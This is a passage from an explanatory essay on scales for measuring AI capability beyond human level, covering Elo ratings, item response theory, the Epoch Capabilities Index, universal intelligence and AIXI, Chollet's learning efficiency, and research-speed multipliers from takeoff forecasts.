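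Task length, group size and the human range may not work as units for measuring AI far beyond human level, and Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees shows why. No number of chimpanzees would design a bridge, however long they worked, so the work of designing one can't be measured in chimpanzee-hours. Every chimpanzee would score zero on an engineering test, so the range between the median chimpanzee and the best one would also be zero, and a human engineer's lead couldn't be divided by it. If AI ever had that kind of advantage over people, all three human units would fail in the same way on the tasks where the advantage was greatest. Evaluators could still give two such systems the same problem and see which one did better.

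## Ratings and indices that compare systems with each other

Evaluators can give many systems the same problems, or have them compete directly, and calculate a rating for each from the results. They can rate people on the same scale, but human ratings are just some of the points on it, so the scale doesn't have to end at human level.

The best-known method comes from chess. The physicist Arpad Elo developed it around 1960, and it predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If player A has the rating Rₐ and player B has the rating Rᵦ, A's expected score in a game is

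E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵦ − Rₐ)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K is a fixed number such as 10. A player who keeps doing better than expected therefore rises until the predictions fit.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 700 | 1.7% |

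A player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7% of the available game points. That is equivalent to about one draw in 29 games, with all the others lost.

Rating gaps also add up. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A is 800 above C, even if A and C have never played each other. A new program can therefore get a rating by playing only opponents near its own strength, and those opponents can be other programs.

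### People and engines in chess

The highest official chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The best program in AI Impacts' chess history was rated 3,558 in July 2020, and engine rating lists have since put the strongest programs above 3,600. Carlsen's peak rating is more than 700 points below that, so at his best he would be expected to score less than 2% in games against them.

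That figure is only a rough estimate, because people and engines are rated in separate pools. Carlsen's rating comes from tournament games against people, while engine ratings come from games against other engines, on hardware and time limits that the testers choose. These games often start from deliberately unbalanced openings, because the strongest engines would otherwise draw most of them. If the testers added 200 points to every engine's rating, the predicted results of engine games would stay the same, but the gap to Carlsen would grow by 200 points.

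Only games between people and engines can put their two rating pools on the same scale, and top players have played few serious matches against engines since the mid-2000s. More matches might not help much. With a gap of 700 points, a person would score an average of 1.7% per game, or about a third of a point in 20 games. The most likely result is 20 losses, which would also be consistent with a gap of 1,500 points.

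The engines' ratings relative to each other don't depend on this link, so the best program's gain of 656 points between 2006 and 2020 would be the same without any human games.

### Questions as opponents

Most AI tests consist of questions rather than contests. Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest for DeepMind's profiles, can put the questions and the test-takers on one scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

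P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. This is Elo's formula in different units, with the question as the opponent.

Suppose that a is 1, System A has an ability of 4 and System B has an ability of 6.

| Difficulty of the question | System A's chance | System B's chance |
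|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The middle question separates the systems far better than the other two. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off this creates for test designers. A thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while a thousand of widely varying difficulty measure a wide range less precisely.

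### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole tests. Their formula for model m's score on test t is

score = σ(αₜ(Cₘ − Dₜ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Most pairs of models therefore have few tests in common, but the method can still compare them through other models that took some of the same tests.

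For example, two tests might each have a slope of 1, with the easier one's difficulty set to 0. Model P scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0. Model Q scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two below the hard test's. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 4. Model R takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which gives it a capability of 5. Although P and R have no test in common, Q's results on both tests put them on the same scale, with R five units above P.

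Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 tests in June 2026. A model needs results on at least four of them. Epoch AI's table from September 2026 includes these values:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
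| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

An earlier edition gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8. Later in September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, about 41 points above GPT-4. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer thezvi gives Claude Fable 5.2's index as 173.4 and that of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as 169.8.

A model's score can change after its release because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. The September table lists 161.6 and 162.5, so the gap shrank from 2 points to 0.9 although neither model had changed. The intervals are several points wide, so the index can't reliably rank models this close together, but it clearly separates both from GPT-4.

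An index can also show how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the top score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar change, but their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The finding is more convincing because METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year.

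Ho and colleagues forecast further growth of 0.55 of their units a year, or about 13 index points. Genewein and colleagues call the method "a sound framework" for such extrapolations, though the two papers share an author, Samuel Albanie. So far the top score has risen faster than forecast, by 23.4 points in the roughly 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or nearly 19 points a year.

### A system that never loses

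Elo ratings and item response models can't give a best estimate for a system that always succeeds. AlphaGo Zero's two matches against earlier versions of AlphaGo are an example. It won 89 of 100 games against the stronger version, and the rating gap that predicts this result is

400 × log₁₀(89/11) ≈ 363 points

AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The Elo gap between them cannot be calculated from that result, because the formula divides wins by losses and there were no losses. A gap of 1,000 points would make 100 straight wins likely, but a larger gap would always make them more likely, so there is no best finite estimate.

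The result does put a lower bound on the rating gap. If the games are independent, a gap below about 607 points would produce 100 straight wins less than 5% of the time. To find out how much larger the gap is, DeepMind would need opponents between the two programs in strength.

Tests have the same limitation. Suppose a system answers 43 equally difficult questions correctly, and a is 1. With 95% confidence, its ability is at least 2.6 units above their difficulty. Ten times as many questions, all answered correctly, would raise this bound to only 5.0. If the original 43 questions were five units harder and the system still solved them all, the bound would rise to 7.6. If it failed some of them, we could make a finite estimate of its ability.

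OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score alone can't show how far Astra's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored at least 98% on ten tests. The initial estimate of its time horizon without written reasoning was 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 minutes to "unbounded". Adding hypothetical tests made the upper end finite, but it ranged from under an hour to 219 hours depending on the assumptions.

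Software can hide this problem. Ho and colleagues' program slightly penalizes large values, so it would return a finite capability estimate even for a model with perfect scores on every test. The penalty would largely determine that estimate.

Errors in a test can also hide differences between the strongest systems. If 5% of a test's answers are wrong, a flawless system scores 95%. The formula assumes that 100% is possible, so a score of 95% gives an estimated ability about 2.9 units above the test's difficulty (at a slope of 1). Every better system would get the same estimate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors limit the highest achievable score on some of their tests.

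### What is a point worth?

The zero point of these scales is set by convention, so the percentage difference between two ratings depends on where the scale starts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives models Elo ratings for office work by comparing their finished products. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes Fable 5's rating of 1,932 as "up 2.2 percent" on Opus 4.8's 1,890. If the scale had started 1,000 points higher, the same 42-point lead would have been 1.5%. Wherever the scale starts, the usual Elo formula implies that Fable 5 should win about 56% of comparisons against Opus 4.8.

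Artificial Analysis (2026) rates Fable 5.1 at 1,853 on the second version of the test, 130 points above Fable 5. Fable 5's rating of 1,723 is 209 points below its rating on the first version, but this doesn't mean the model got worse.

The unit is also a convention. Ho and colleagues set the slope of one test, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls absolute index values meaningless by themselves, but says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

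That last claim depends on the formula too. One could replace every capability C with C′ = e^C and every difficulty D with D′ = e^D, and rewrite the formula as

score = C′^α / (C′^α + D′^α)

This predicts exactly the same scores, but the gaps between models change.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.65 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
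| Exponential scale | 4.95 | 8.08 | 14.15 | 3.13 | 6.07 |

The two gaps are similar in size on the original scale, but the second is almost twice the first on the new scale. Steady growth on the original scale would be exponential on the new one. No test result can show which scale is right, so Lewis's objection to equal units of ability applies to the index too. An evaluator can choose the original scale because it makes trends simple, but a straight line on that scale doesn't prove that ability is growing at a constant rate.

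A 15-point gap also doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in the work a model can do. Judging by the two anchor models, 15 points equal about 0.63 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. A gain of that size would raise a model's score from 50% to about 65% on a test with a slope of 1, and to 96% on a test five times as steep. A model that already scores 99% would gain almost nothing on either test.

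By Epoch AI's rough conversion, a gain of five points on the index went with about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, which implies 3.4 doublings, from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 38 hours. That is close to the working week that The Information reported for Astra. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Even from a correct time horizon, an employer can't tell how much useful work a model will finish.

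### Uneven abilities and circular wins

A single rating works best when the system that is better at one task is also better at the others. This is roughly true of AI models. On tests with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in much the same data. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

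Overall progress can hide such differences. Fable 5.2 has the highest index, and thezvi describes its gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important. Yet it scored 60% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, while the best earlier Claude model scored 62%. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, which help show these differences. It also warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores even if they are very capable in their field.

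The general score also depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that if Epoch AI split one test into two similar halves and entered them separately, that test would get about twice the weight.

Direct contests can produce cycles of wins that Elo ratings can't represent, and a better selection of tests can't solve this problem. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. From the first two results, Elo's formula predicts that A will win about 84% of its games against C, but A wins only 30%. If all three pairs play equally often, the systems end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing.

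In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won nearly all its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by luring it into unusual blunders. Amateurs could easily beat the new program but would have no chance against KataGo in normal play. The new program's rating would depend mostly on whether it played KataGo or people. Evaluators can reveal such cycles by publishing the results of each pairing alongside the ratings.

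### Running out of human-written tests

Epoch AI writes that its index, like Elo ratings, has no maximum. The formula has no upper limit, but a sceptic can object that people write most of the tests, so the index cannot measure further progress once a system solves everything people can write and mark. Well before then, the index may mostly reflect skills that are easy to test. Ho and colleagues say their collection of tests is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning, and falls far short of covering all economically useful work.

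The objection holds for any fixed collection of tests, which can measure only up to its hardest usable question, but that question can be far harder than any one person could answer. Unlike the percentage score in *A Definition of AGI*, the index can also include harder tests without changing what a score means, as long as some systems take both the old and new tests.

Computers can generate harder questions for some tasks. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, and the system being tested must recover them from the product. Longer primes make the problem harder, but the answer is always easy to check. This measures only skill at factoring, though. Writing good questions about medicine or management is much harder, and when AI models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Evaluators also can't estimate how difficult a new question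 is until some systems sometimes answer it correctly. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because few models have done well on them yet.

Contests don't need questions with known answers, because a stronger opponent makes the task harder. In a game such as chess, the rules decide who won, so games between programs can keep measuring their relative strength until they play perfectly. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style tests out of its index because its method requires scores between 0 and 1. It could include them by scoring each system on its win rate against a fixed opponent, and adding a stronger opponent once the best systems win every time.

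Office work has no rules that decide the winner, so somebody has to judge it. Suppose a judge recognises the better of two reports 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. The better system then wins 20% + 80%/2 = 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points. Its lead would still be 70 points if its reports were far better in ways the judge couldn't see. A better way to check the reports, such as waiting to see whether their predictions came true, could solve this, but adding stronger systems to the comparison wouldn't.

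## Definitions of intelligence that leave humans out

Ratings can extend past human level, but they depend on the tests or opponents that evaluators choose. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without reference to humans or to any particular list of tests.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the best-known attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans. Its informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

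An agent is anything that takes actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and gets a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

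The formula for universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, as long as the total reward it pays never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

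There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers but continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and agents that expect simple patterns similarly score higher on average under Legg and Hutter's formula.

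Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.0009. An agent that earns 0.5 in all three scores 0.14. Because simpler environments get more weight, Legg and Hutter think the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very simple program that records which actions have earned rewards before and usually repeats them.

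No part of the formula refers to people. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard is just another agent.

### The top of the scale

Universal intelligence scores still cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so does the reward in each environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest achievable score.

AIXI begins by treating every computable environment as possible and the simpler ones as more likely. It updates these probabilities after each observation, then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

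AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but a lucky agent can beat it in some of them. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" Players who say yes get the note, until the 13th, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player would have spotted the pattern by then, say yes, and die. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no, and survive.

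This maximum is a real limit, unlike the end of a human scale, because mathematicians have proved that no agent can have a higher average. No computer can reach it, since AIXI needs calculations that no computer can complete. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the end of a continuum, with AGI and even ASI below it.

AIXI is also a way of learning, not a trained system, so an AIXI that had seen no data would easily lose to a language model at a history quiz. Genewein and colleagues say a fair comparison would first give AIXI the model's training data. A specialised method might still win on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the tests became broader.

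### Costs and replies

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the true value but never finish. They say this makes it hard to build a practical test.

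Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Evaluators could estimate universal intelligence by testing agents in randomly generated environments. Genewein and colleagues add that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, though the simplest need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They use the score to clarify what intelligence would mean over wider and wider sets of tasks, not to grade actual systems.

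The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. Suppose Agent A earns the full reward in one environment and nothing in another, while Agent B does the reverse.

| Language | First environment | Second environment | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 bits | 8 bits | 0.125 | 0.004 |
| Y | 8 bits | 3 bits | 0.004 | 0.125 |

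Agent A can score far above agent B when environments are described in language X, but far below B in language Y. A fixed program can translate descriptions between the two languages, which limits how much an environment's weight can change. But even a 20-bit translator allows a change by a factor of about a million (2²⁰). Legg and Hutter admit that the order of agents can change and that they know of no elegant solution. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. Genewein and colleagues are more concerned, and say the choice of language may matter in practice.

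A third problem is that the formula averages over worlds nobody cares about. If the shortest description of chess is 1,000 bits long, going from hopeless to perfect at chess can raise the score by at most 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301). Medicine would presumably need a much longer description, so it would count for even less. An agent gets far more credit for mastering a pointless game with a 10-bit description.

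Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the tasks to those "of current and future human interest", or giving such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Weighting is a milder change, and they suggest doing it through the choice of reference machine. Evaluators could then use the dependence on a language to their advantage by picking one in which important tasks have short descriptions. People would influence which tasks count, but human ability still wouldn't set the highest score.

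*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. The weights then need some other justification, and different weights can change how agents rank.

Critics also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other on average if all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter answer that their average weights problems unequally, so the theorem doesn't apply. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes the more practical objection that a system with finite energy can't become good at an unlimited number of tasks. This is a good reason not to make the top score an engineering goal, but it matters less for a measure, which can compare two machines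 even if neither will ever reach the maximum.

### A test for any agent

In the late 1990s, before universal intelligence was proposed, José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed a practical test based on program length. In their C-Test, test-takers fill in missing letters in sequences, and each sequence has a complexity based on the length and running time of the programs that produce it. Including the running time makes the complexity computable, so the test-setter can rate a question's difficulty without first finding out how many people get it right. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which combines two patterns, has a complexity of 12 and continues with g.

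People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that it only tests prediction. An agent in the real world also has to act, and its actions affect what happens next.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive version, the anytime intelligence test. It is meant for any agent, slow or fast, inept or brilliant. The evaluator can stop the test at any time and still get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, though a longer test gives a better estimate.

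A fixed test can't evaluate an unfamiliar agent well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note in their slides that intelligence is harder to evaluate the less one knows about the test-taker. An agent that needs an hour for each action may never finish a long exercise, and easy exercises show almost nothing about a very capable agent. The anytime test therefore starts with short, simple environments and moves to longer, more complex ones when the agent does well.

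In the 2011 news release *On the hunt for universal intelligence*, one of the researchers calls the work "a first step" toward evaluating humans, other animals, machines and extraterrestrials in a unified way.

This approach could partly solve the problem of running out of human-written tests, because a computer generates the environments and calculates the rewards. But the tests can only use environments that the computer can run in a reasonable time, and a randomly generated environment is unlikely to resemble a task people want done. Excelling in a thousand of them would show that an agent can find hidden patterns, but it wouldn't show that the agent can do practical work such as running a hospital.

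### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can give a system skill by writing it into the program or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. Leaving out some details, an agent's intelligence is the average over those tasks of

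(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the agent starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalising is hard when the final test differs greatly from what the agent practised.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game, and both start with 1 unit of prior knowledge. One needs 2 units of experience and the other needs 11. Skill is divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, which is 3 for the first program and 12 for the second, so by this measure the first is four times as intelligent on this task. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives fast learners higher scores, because slow learners miss out on rewards, but it doesn't lower an agent's score for built-in knowledge.

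Chollet's formula for intelligence doesn't mention people, and a machine could learn far more efficiently than any person. But he wants researchers to "benchmark progress specifically against human intelligence", though he accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes his call for human benchmarks and rejects it.

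Chollet's practical tests bring back the human baseline because nobody knows how to count all the prior knowledge and experience in a person or a large language model. His ARC puzzles avoid this problem by relying only on basic ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as objects and counting, so that test-takers start from roughly the same point. People's results then indicate how much practice a puzzle should need. ARC-AGI-3 turns this into a score by dividing the number of actions humans take by the number the AI takes, with a cap close to the human result.

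That score leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. A model may have read trillions of words before it sees its first puzzle, but the score counts only the actions it takes in the game. Removing the cap would show how many fewer actions a model needs than people do, but the score still wouldn't measure learning efficiency in Chollet's full sense.

### Two proposals from 2026

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, keeps Chollet's focus on learning and drops the human benchmark. It argues that Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are bad at it, since even an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say human brains are general because they could learn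 anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Both sides can be right, because one is talking about what brains could do without limits and the other about what brains can do with the limits they have. A measure of actual systems has to take those limits into account.

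The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The first half of this definition still uses humans as the reference point, but the proposed measure, how quickly a system acquires new skills, is not capped at human level.

To measure speed, however, evaluators have to decide when a system has learned a skill. Here are two invented systems practising the same task.

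| Hours of practice | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% |

A reaches a 90% target three times as fast as B, but B reaches 95% within five hours and A may never do so. If evaluators set the target at human level, the measure would still distinguish a system that needs a minute from one that needs an hour. But it wouldn't show how much better than people each system eventually became.

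The paper also doesn't define "useful", though it mentions economic value and social agreement as possible standards. It dismisses testing skills one by one as endless work, but evaluators can't measure how fast a system learns without giving it tasks to learn. They would need a sample of tasks that are new to every system, and the choice of sample would affect the result.

*The Relativity of AGI* makes such choices part of the definition. Under its proposal, a claim that a system is AGI must specify four things:

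1. the set of possible tasks
2. how likely each task is to come up
3. how to score performance
4. the limits on computing, memory, practice, time and tools

The basic measure is the system's average score on tasks drawn in this way. To count as AGI, a system must also meet a list of conditions, such as learning from limited practice, benefiting from earlier tasks and coping with small changes to a task. Evaluators could apply this framework to people, but it doesn't require comparing systems with them.

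The paper shows that changing the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on 96%. If evaluators replace 2% of the tasks with ones the system always fails, its success rate falls to about 94% (0.98 × 96%), and it no longer qualifies.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect. The proof doesn't support that for every system, because it uses a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that succeeds on every task in the original mix would still pass after any change of less than 5%. The result is a good reason to state the task mix and the margin by which a system passes, but it doesn't show that a small change in the mix could overturn every claim of broad ability.

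The proposal doesn't remove caps either. For most of its results, the paper scores performance from 0 to 1. If 1 means perfect performance, the only cap is the task's own limit. But evaluators could instead set 1 at the level of a good professional and count anything better as 1, which would cap scores at human level even though the definition never mentions people.

### What would a score mean for people?

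The main objection to these proposals is that without a human reference, nobody can say what a score means for people. Suppose one machine has a universal intelligence of 0.61 and another has 0.64. The second performs better on average across the weighted environments, but a hospital manager couldn't tell from the scores whether either could do a nurse's work, and a regulator couldn't tell whether people could still supervise them.

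Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would fall on their scale. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people, or might be ahead of them.

An evaluator could give people the same test as the machine and mark their scores on a scale that continues above human level. The C-Test makes this possible for letter sequences. Human scores give readers a familiar point of comparison, but the comparison is useful only if the test involves things they care about. A machine that beats everyone at abstract patterns could still be worse than most people at planning a house move.

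Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026). The report uses universal intelligence to argue that ability extends far beyond human level, but it describes what AGI and ASI would be able to do by comparing them with a median person and with large groups of experts.

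## Research-speed multipliers

A research-speed multiplier is how many times as fast research advances with AI as without it. At a multiplier of 5, a year of research with AI yields as much progress as five years without it. Because the multiplier is expressed in human research time, people can readily interpret it, unlike a universal intelligence score. It also has no cap at human level, since AI could in principle make research 10 or 1,000 times as fast.

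The best-known version applies to AI research itself. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares two versions of a leading AI project, one that may use AI to improve its algorithms and one that may not. Neither may add much computing power, so the multiplier covers only software, meaning algorithms and data. Its value is the number of weeks the project without AI would need to match one week of progress by the project with it.

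### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a multiplier for each of four milestones. They also estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help and without more computing power for training.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human research needed to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 | 4 years |
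| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| ASI | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best professional | 2,000 | |

The first three must also work 30 times as fast as the best person, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has researchers. "Vastly better" follows the AI Futures Project's definition, which is based on the human range.

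These figures give a forecast in calendar time. Suppose a step takes Y years of human research, and the multiplier grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ along the way. The step then takes

T = (Y / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

years. For the 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, this gives 0.30 years, or less than four months. The 95 years after that take 0.16 years, or two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation has the same medians for both steps. It gives 0.3 years for the first step, where the formula gives 0.4, partly because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Altogether, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

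An AI at any of the last three milestones would be as good as the best AI researcher, so testing only for that can't distinguish them. The multiplier can, because it is 25 at the first, 250 at the second and 2,000 at the third.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured these multipliers, because the systems don't exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland built the 25 up in steps:

- If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Drawing on informal polls of researchers, they estimate that this shortage would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, and 30 × 0.22 ≈ 7.
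- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by another 3, because extra people help less than extra speed.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which multiplies it by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95.

The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Another method, which multiplied together the effects of all the ways such an AI might help, gave 417. They set that estimate aside because it felt too high. A third method started from a survey of five current and former employees of AI companies and gave 24.

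For the two highest milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on a survey of eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers, counting just their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best person, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 gives the 2,000 for ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuitive judgement. Its widest 80% interval is for the time between the last two milestones, which they estimate at 95 years, and runs from 2.4 years to a million.

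AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. A large part of the delay comes from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. For example, if the remaining research would take humans six years, it takes two years with an average multiplier of 3 and four years with an average of 1.5.

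### A share of the work

Anthropic measures its progress differently, with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

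Anthropic rated its own AI research from internal records, including Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

This index measures coverage, so it can't exceed 100%. Suppose Claude led all of Anthropic's research by 2028, and the research then went 10 times as fast as people could manage alone, 20 times the year after and 40 times the year after that. The index would stay at 100% while the multiplier doubled twice.

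The two measures can also diverge well below the cap. If Claude leads a task but takes as long as a person would, the share rises but research goes no faster. The index is still useful because it shows how much of the work people direct closely, which a multiplier doesn't. A company could have a multiplier of 3 with people checking every step, or with hardly anyone checking.

### Slow steps

How much a given share can speed up the whole depends on the rest of the work. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

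m = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If 40% of the work goes ten times as fast, the total time falls from 100% to 60% + 4% = 64%, and m = 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56. Even if that 40% took no time at all, m would only be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
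| 26% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
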